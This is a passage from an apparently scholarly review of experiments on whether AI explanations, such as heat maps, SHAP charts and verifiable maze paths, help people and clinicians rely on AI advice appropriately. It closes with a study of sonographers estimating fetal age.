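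Fok and Weld (2023) object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case in *In Search of Verifiability*. Two people might submit identical loan applications and receive the same prediction from the model, but one repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if people follow the model whenever they have reason to expect it to do better than they would. RAIR and RSR are still useful over many cases because they measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. With a single patient, though, the doctor must decide based on expectations alone, and an explanation can help only by changing them.

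### What a convincing explanation is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an explanation should change the doctor's expectation that the model is right. The model is still right on 80 X-rays in 100, but now explains each answer. Suppose the doctor finds the explanations convincing for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, which makes 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Answers with convincing explanations are then right in 72 cases out of 90, or 80%, the same rate as without explanations. Rejecting the other ten answers would do harm, because eight of them are right.

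The result changes if the explanations convince in 90% of right cases but only 30% of wrong ones.

| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Unconvincing | 8 | 14 | 36% |

As a formula,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})=\frac{0.9\times0.8}{0.9\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=\frac{0.72}{0.78}\approx 0.92$$

The doctor can now accept the 78 convincing answers and judge the other 22 X-rays unaided. At 60% accuracy, the doctor gets about 13 of these right, for a total of 72 + 13 = 85 right answers. This is human-AI synergy, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

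The gain depends on how accurate the doctor is on those 22 rejected X-rays. The model is right on 36% of them, so the doctor has to do better than that. If explanations tend to be unconvincing because the images are blurred, the doctor may struggle to read those images too. If the doctor were right on only 30% of the 22, the total would be about 79 correct answers, slightly fewer than the model gets alone.

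Convincing advice is more reliable because of the ratio between the two rates, here 90 to 30. If developers tuned an explanation system until it convinced doctors in 99% of cases where the AI was right and 90% of cases where it was wrong, the system would be more persuasive but less useful, since convincing advice would be right only 81% of the time.

Experimenters who look only at overall scores can overlook whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise a score for appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people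 followed wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

### Making an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Their main example is a maze for which the model's answer is that a path leads to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either accept this answer blindly or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the user can trace it and reject the answer if the path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. Finding a colouring may take exponentially long, but checking one only requires looking at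 each connection.

A poor model can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. In another of their examples, a model picks the right label for an image from 1,000 options only 10% of the time, but users can always tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the model's right answers and label the rest unaided, raising their accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

Feature attributions rarely allow such a check. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. The highlights make the wrong answer look credible. Highlighting does work for a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source answers it.

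An explanation may still expose a fault, for instance if a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions. The explanation for a wrong answer is often plausible, and an answer with a bad explanation may still be right. Even a doctor who isn't misled in either case has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a valid path through the maze is valid however the model found it.

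Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and model achieved synergy. In the other 24, people and model achieved synergy only three times, and in those three cases they also achieved it when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. Their account makes predictions that others could test. For example, if the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, they expect synergy when the model draws the shortest path to each exit, but not when it draws only the shortest path to the exit it chose.

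In medicine, how much a doctor can verify depends on the prediction. No explanation can verify that the 71-year-old will have a stroke within ten years, because that depends partly on events that neither the doctor nor the model can predict. The doctor can check more of an explanation about her X-ray. If it cites the width of her heart, the doctor can measure it, although an accurate measurement would not prove that she has heart failure.

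### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people also weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. If reading an explanation takes as long as answering the question, many people will accept the AI's advice without checking it. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier.

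They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The easy, medium and hard mazes measured 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. On hard mazes, the highlighted path reduced overreliance, but it made no detectable difference on easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, and suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough.

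The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions on hard mazes when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

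In the last study, 76 people chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. The credits they were willing to give up measured how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

These studies are good evidence that overreliance on AI depends on the circumstances, but weaker evidence about the explanations that doctors get. Every wrong answer in the studies came with a visible mistake, so a careful reader would have found the explanation convincing in 0% of wrong cases, compared with 30% in the X-ray example. A SHAP chart has no such mistake to look for, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind do not necessarily show users whether a prediction is true.

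They had first tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text, but stopped early because the effect did not appear to be large. They think even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. This complicates Fok and Weld's account, since factual questions about a trusted text are one of their best cases for verification. A checkable explanation may add little if people can find the answer almost as quickly without it. A weakness of the cost-benefit account is that its supporters can blame almost any failure on a task that was too easy, unless they measure beforehand how much effort the task takes.

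Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by making users wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance. However, people also rejected correct advice more often, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that explanations with parts left out reduced overreliance in shortest-path puzzles and proofreading. The easiest explanation to read may therefore not be the best one, because a gap can make people examine the problem themselves.

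Doctors have more at stake than people paid a few cents to solve mazes, so checking should be more worthwhile for them, but they also have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead.

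## Experiments that compare AI advice with and without explanations

The doctor in the X-ray example got 60 of 100 images right when working alone and 78 after seeing the model's advice. Suppose the model had also drawn heat maps to explain its advice, and the doctor had scored 79. That would be 19 more than the doctor scored alone, but 18 of those came from the advice itself. To find out what explanations add, researchers have to compare people who get advice with explanations to people who get the same advice without them.

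Comparing people who get explained AI advice with people working alone can overstate the benefit of the explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected eight studies in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but in all eight the AI alone did better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with explained advice. The AI was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better to copy every answer. In another, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen in patients, explained advice raised people's AUC from 0.66 to 0.78, but the AI alone scored 0.81.

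An experiment should also record how well the AI does alone. The comparison depends on what the unexplained advice includes. Most models can give a confidence score with each answer, and a user who sees "63% confident" already has reason to be careful. An explanation might therefore improve on a bare answer but add nothing to an answer with a confidence score.

### Early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes that researchers cannot vary or measure interpretability directly. They can only vary things that might affect it and then measure what people do. The paper's experiments varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its internal workings. They measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far people's own answers departed from it, and whether people noticed its errors. People may fail to notice that a model's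 predicted price for a flat is absurd even if they can work out that prediction by hand.

Bansal and colleagues report that in one of the experiments on estimating house prices, people were wrong by $331,000 on average when working alone and by $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was wrong by $200,000. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a later study of how experts delegate work to AI, cites the house price research as evidence that explanations can overload people with information. Overload would presumably make people worse at catching bad predictions, and helping them catch those is one of the main reasons for showing them how a model works.

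Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had little chance to help in the studies they reviewed, because the AI was far more accurate than its users and there were few cases where the users knew better. So they chose test items on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same with book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of each set, while people in pilot tests were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. A third group answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

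About 100 people recruited online took part in each condition. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME highlighted as evidence for the AI's answer. Some people also saw the words that counted against it. In an "adaptive" version, those words appeared only when the AI's confidence was relatively low. Because the automatic highlights might have been poor, one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand. For the LSAT, the explanations were short written arguments based on a preparation book.

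On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when LIME highlighted the evidence for the answer. The AI alone scored 84%, so both assisted groups achieved human-AI synergy, meaning they outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Every other assisted group did the same on all three tasks, but no kind of explanation, including the hand-picked phrases, produced a detectable improvement over the confidence score.

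The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues think seeing obvious mistakes may have led them to rely on the AI less.

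The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this did not raise their accuracy, since someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. People still liked these explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Asking users whether explanations are helpful can therefore give a misleading picture of whether they improve accuracy.

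*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a way to change how people use AI advice instead of improving the explanations. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. It mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", roughly those who enjoy thinking hard. A hospital could not assume the same design would help its most hurried or least interested doctors, who may need it most.

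### What the experiments show when pooled

Small experiments give unreliable answers about small effects, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Because accuracy on beer reviews and accuracy on diagnoses are not directly comparable, they first convert each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{average with explained advice}-\text{average in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

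The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means explained advice raised accuracy by 5 points. Many meta-analyses use a version of the SMD called Hedges' g, which corrects for a bias in small samples.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment used tasks with right and wrong answers, assigned people to separate groups and showed explanations during the task. About 4,600 participants contributed to the comparison between explained AI advice and no AI, and about 7,700 to the comparison between explained and unexplained advice.

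| What Haag compared | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained and unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without experiments at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explained advice would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no AI, but only about 1 point over unexplained advice. If the scores also followed a bell curve, a random person given explained advice would outscore a random person given unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time.

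Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The SMD for explained over unexplained advice was 0.28 in the four high-risk experiments and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Haag therefore concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. The larger benefit over no AI does not depend on the high-risk experiments, since it was 0.62 in the low-risk ones.

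The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with unexplained advice, feature attributions had an SMD of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the SMD for feature attributions was significantly above zero, but this does not show that they work better than the others. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes 0.11, so counterfactuals could easily be just as good.

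The average does not seem to be near zero because large benefits in many experiments cancelled out harm in many others. Haag found moderate variation between results, but most of it came from five estimates, and removing them left an SMD of 0.10. Schemmer and colleagues also found a small benefit over unexplained advice in a 2022 meta-analysis, but with only nine articles it was not statistically significant.

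By the usual formula, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09. Bansal and colleagues had 100 people per group, which gave them the same chance of detecting an SMD of about 0.4. Their failure to find a benefit is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. When an experiment of that size does report a significant benefit, the estimate is probably too high.

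Haag's result is too narrow to show that explanations don't work. It covers accuracy but not the time people take or what they learn for later cases. Some of the unexplained advice came with confidence scores and some did not. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so the result is weak evidence about the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. Average accuracy can also stay almost unchanged when explanations make people more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews.

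### Synergy and feedback

Haag's comparison shows whether explanations improve on unexplained advice, but not whether people with explained advice do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to compare people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Combining them tended to produce gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. People who overrule a more accurate system will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, which explains the losses.

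In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents could have missed studies or misread designs, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the one in the researchers' earlier work, which used an almost entirely different set of studies.

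The new analysis also found that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. This may be compatible with Haag's finding, because the analysis compared experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks or models. The analysis measured the benefit against people working alone, and it tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a source of hypotheses.

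Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suggest that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined its studies (74 by their count) and found that participants typically attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 items. Only 10 of the studies had at least one condition in which participants were told the right answer after each item.

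An explanation may be hard to use without feedback on which of the model's answers were right. The doctor in the X-ray example could benefit from convincing explanations because they were more common when the model was right. Without feedback, a person has to guess whether convincing explanations are more common with right answers.

The re-analysis fits this idea. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it tended to be positive (g = 0.30), but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

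None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, however, so the ones that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. For example, participants in experiments by Bansal and colleagues achieved synergy when they got feedback and explanations, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But they also achieved it with feedback and only a confidence score. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to that of people, which makes synergy easier to reach with or without explanations.

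A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should improve accuracy more in the groups with feedback. Such a result would be easier to apply in parts of medicine where feedback comes quickly. A doctor who suspects heart failure from an X-ray may have an ultrasound result within days, but one who estimates a ten-year stroke risk may never learn whether the estimate was good.

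### Confidence, trust and responsibility

Explanations can affect people even when they leave accuracy unchanged. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to choose. Participants answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a heat map or a written argument explaining that answer. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

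| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw an explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. The rise in confidence is small, but in a clinic it could have consequences the experiment did not measure, because a doctor who feels surer of a diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

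The staged design separates the two effects in the same person, but it may understate what explanations can do, because people who have just settled on an answer may be reluctant to change it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on the same kind of puzzle with five separate groups of 20 people. Those working alone were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding heat maps, written explanations or probabilities made no detectable difference, though with groups this small only a very large difference would have been detectable. In their experiment on LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model did make a very large difference, raising accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, although the AI was right only 60% of the time.

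In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that cancel each other out, which might explain why explanations fail to protect people from wrong advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received advice from a model but no feedback, and about half also saw SHAP scores for the advice. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of the inputs to make it give clearly wrong answers.

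People who saw the scores found the AI more transparent. When the analysis accounted for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent gave up right answers for wrong advice less often. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up right answers more often. The analysis found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes by following good advice.

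The shift in responsibility is a plausible danger in medicine, where doctors remain accountable whatever the model recommends. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility by questionnaire after the task, so these attitudes were correlated with people's decisions but may not have caused them. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might have called it competent and responsible afterwards to justify doing so.

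### Handing a task to the AI

In all these experiments, people saw the AI's advice and then decided what to do with it. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in *Information Systems Research*, tested a different use of explanations. Professionals had to choose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI whose answer they could not see. To choose well, they needed to know which cases they were likely to get wrong.

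In the first of its two experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments. Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw SHAP charts of how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, generally affected the AI's predictions. They got no explanations for the four apartments. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 10% of the listing price.

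The agents were very overconfident. Without explanations, they expected to be accurate 54.2% of the time but were accurate only 10.8% of the time. The agents who saw the charts expected 43.7%, which was still far too optimistic. Their opinion of the AI's ability did not change significantly. They seem to have learned something about their own limits, perhaps because the AI gave weight to features that they had neglected. In the second experiment, the effect occurred mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the participants' own.

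Agents with explanations delegated 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for agents without them. The average error, counting both the agents' own predictions and those they delegated, was €183,929 with explanations and €335,426 without. Delegating more often to the AI, which was much better at the task, would by itself have reduced the error to about €290,000, assuming the average errors on kept and delegated apartments stayed the same. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing better which apartments to delegate.

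Another possibility is that the charts taught the agents to price apartments better. To check this, the researchers made each agent decide about one apartment before seeing any details. Better pricing skills would have helped with these apartments too, but the agents who had seen the charts did no better on the ones they kept.

The second experiment repeated the test with 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Explanations raised the share of loans they delegated from 53.5% to 59.1%, and overall accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell more on loans that people usually got wrong (from 67.5% to 61.0%) than on loans they usually got right (from 69.8% to 66.2%). This is better than a general loss of confidence, which would lead people to delegate easy and hard cases alike.

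These results, from professionals doing tasks close to their own work, are some of the most encouraging for explanations. They also suggest that an explanation may be more useful before a decision than alongside it. A doctor who learned that a model gave great weight to a sign she usually ignored might send it the X-rays where that sign mattered. But this helps only if the model has learned something true, and if it has learned a shortcut instead, the same explanation could make her doubt her own sound judgment.

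The estate agents did not achieve synergy either. If the AI had priced every apartment, the average error would have been €113,524, well below the €183,929 of the agents who saw explanations. Giving each apartment to whichever of the two would price it more accurately would have reduced the error further, to €92,450, so the agents priced some apartments better than the AI. Even with explanations, they could not identify those apartments reliably enough to do better than delegating every apartment to the AI.

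## Experiments with doctors using diagnostic models

Doctors should be better able to use explanations than people judging beer reviews or mazes. A radiologist who sees that a model has highlighted a patient's collarbone knows that pneumonia does not occur there.

Researchers have to give doctors some wrong advice to find out whether this knowledge protects patients. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always right because the researchers wanted to keep the study short. In such an experiment, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

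### Heat maps of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians bad advice in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They reviewed online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

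The clinicians judged two patients unaided and were right 73% of the time. For the next six, they saw an AI model's rating of each diagnosis, and half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Three of the six sets of ratings came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate and three from a biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs.

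| Model | Change in accuracy with ratings only | Change with ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps exposed the bias, but clinicians who saw them still lost about 9 points of accuracy, compared with 11 for those who saw only the ratings. The 95% interval for this benefit of about 2 points, from −2.7 to 7.2, includes zero. The maps may have helped moderately, but they did not restore the lost accuracy. With the standard model, they added 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

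The Hospitalist reports that the biased model mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, meaning they diagnosed more illnesses that the patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that her team meant the highlights to be obviously wrong and had expected people to notice.

One possible reason they did not is that, as Rudin objects, a heat map shows which parts of an image a network used but not what it detected there. A clinician who saw highlighted bones would have to guess that the model was estimating the patient's age, and then make the diagnosis without its help. Each clinician also saw only three patients with biased ratings, which left little opportunity to notice a pattern. The study's main weakness is that it was an online survey, with participants younger than the average clinician and no real patients to examine.

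Other experiments with wrong advice had similar results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores. In an eye-tracking study that they cite, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

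### Accuracy with and without explanations

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports one of the clearest benefits for doctors. Radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on X-rays without them. Radiologists who received AI advice without explanations averaged 79.1%, and those who received explained advice averaged 83.8%.

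Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%. If this is the share of diseased images that the radiologists caught, explanations helped only with healthy images, where false alarms fell from about 32% to about 23%. Fewer false alarms could mean fewer unnecessary scans and biopsies. The difference of 4.7 points is much larger than Haag's pooled estimate would suggest, but its interval runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points, so the true benefit may be modest.

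Ud Din and colleagues describe a less encouraging study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions, always in the same order.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map | 88.5% |

The extra 0.8 points with heat maps were not statistically significant and might reflect practice, because the heat maps came last. When explanations prompted the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. In another study in the review, 16 orthopaedic doctors were no more accurate when coloured heat maps accompanied the AI's predictions.

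A heat map may also have no effect because doctors ignore the advice. In a trial that Ud Din and colleagues describe, researchers added an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps to the workflow of an emergency department where 45 physicians were reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The trial is better evidence about daily practice than an online survey, but it cannot show whether the physicians would have responded differently to advice without an explanation.

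### Marked regions and typical cases

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two alternatives to heat maps for explaining an AI's reading of an X-ray. The "local" explanation was a box around the suspicious part of the X-ray. The "global" explanation was a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from the training images, with a statement that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray.

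The participants were 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, gives their accuracy.

| AI's advice | With a box | With a typical example |
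|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped more than typical examples when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference could easily be chance, although the study had few such cases and might have missed a real difference. If both differences are real, boxes would give better average accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital that cared most about catching the AI's errors might still prefer typical examples, but even with those, physicians were wrong on nearly three quarters of the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

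The physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box and were quicker to go along with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", but it is a measure of behaviour and so is closer to reliance than to trust. The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ clearly between the two kinds of explanation.

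The boxes could have produced these results in two ways. A box may make people more likely to follow the AI's advice, which helps when the AI is right. It may also make the advice easier to check, as Fok and Weld would predict, because the physician knows where to look for the pneumonia. If so, physicians should also have caught more of the AI's errors, and these results show no sign of that.

The study's biggest weakness is that all the advice came with an explanation. It therefore cannot show whether boxes were more helpful than advice alone, or whether typical examples were less helpful. The physicians also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it is unclear how many of their errors the AI caused. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which tested written explanations in radiology, included a control group that received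 no advice. The explanations in Prinster and Mahmood's experiment were also better than most doctors would get, because three expert radiologists prepared them by hand, whereas a box computed by a real model might miss the abnormality.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that explained its diagnoses using concepts dermatologists already know. The AI classified magnified photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a nevus, a harmless mole. It also named the visual characteristics that supported its answer and outlined where they appeared.

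Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. In the first phase they saw the AI's answer, and in the second they also saw its explanation.

| | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 51 taking part online | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| 25 taking part on site | 84.0% | 86.3% |

The figures are balanced accuracies. The overall gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (P = 0.013), but the gain in the smaller on-site group was not. Each dermatologist saw eight images of each kind, so one more correct answer raised their balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. The average gain was therefore a little under half a correct answer per dermatologist.

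Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. The explanations did not necessarily cause all 20 declines, because one lapse of attention is enough to lower a score by 6.25 points and some people would have done worse in any second round.

The order of the phases could explain the gain. All the dermatologists saw the AI's answers without explanations first, then diagnosed the same 16 images in the second phase, at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues did not tell them the images were the same, and cite research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, so it is less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular moles. But they could also have improved because they were more used to the task, the screen or the AI, or because they tried harder the second time. Chanda and colleagues mention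 differences in diligence as a limitation.

Randomising the order, or adding a control group that saw unexplained answers in both phases, would have dealt with most of this problem. If the control group had also gained 2.8 points, the explanations would not account for any of the gain. The study is compatible with a small benefit from explanations but is not strong evidence for one.

The dermatologists probably did not achieve human-AI synergy either. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the larger set of images from which the researchers drew theirs, compared with the dermatologists' 82.7%. The dermatologists' reliance on the AI barely changed between the phases. In the 753 pairs of readings for which the researchers analysed eye movements, they agreed with the AI 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with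 the AI than when they agreed, which suggests that they were not accepting its answers blindly.

An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence but produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy. This later study found a gain in accuracy but did not measure trust.

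Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in accuracy. The new AI was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation in which it was most confident, while the old one showed all of them. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, which may have let them focus more on the diagnosis. These reasons are plausible, but chance could also explain why one study found a significant effect and the other did not.

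The earlier study also tested whether explanations raise trust because doctors trust an AI that reasons as they do. When a dermatologist and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was higher if they had cited similar characteristics, but the correlation was only 0.087, so most of the variation in trust must have come from something else. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that the dermatologists found familiar explanations plausible, not that they could tell when the AI was right.

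### Large differences between clinicians

An average can hide opposite reactions to explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in enough detail to look at each person separately. The participants estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head.

The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third. The model compared parts of each image with prototypes from its training images, and the explanation highlighted the matching regions.

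| Measure | Alone | With the estimate | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

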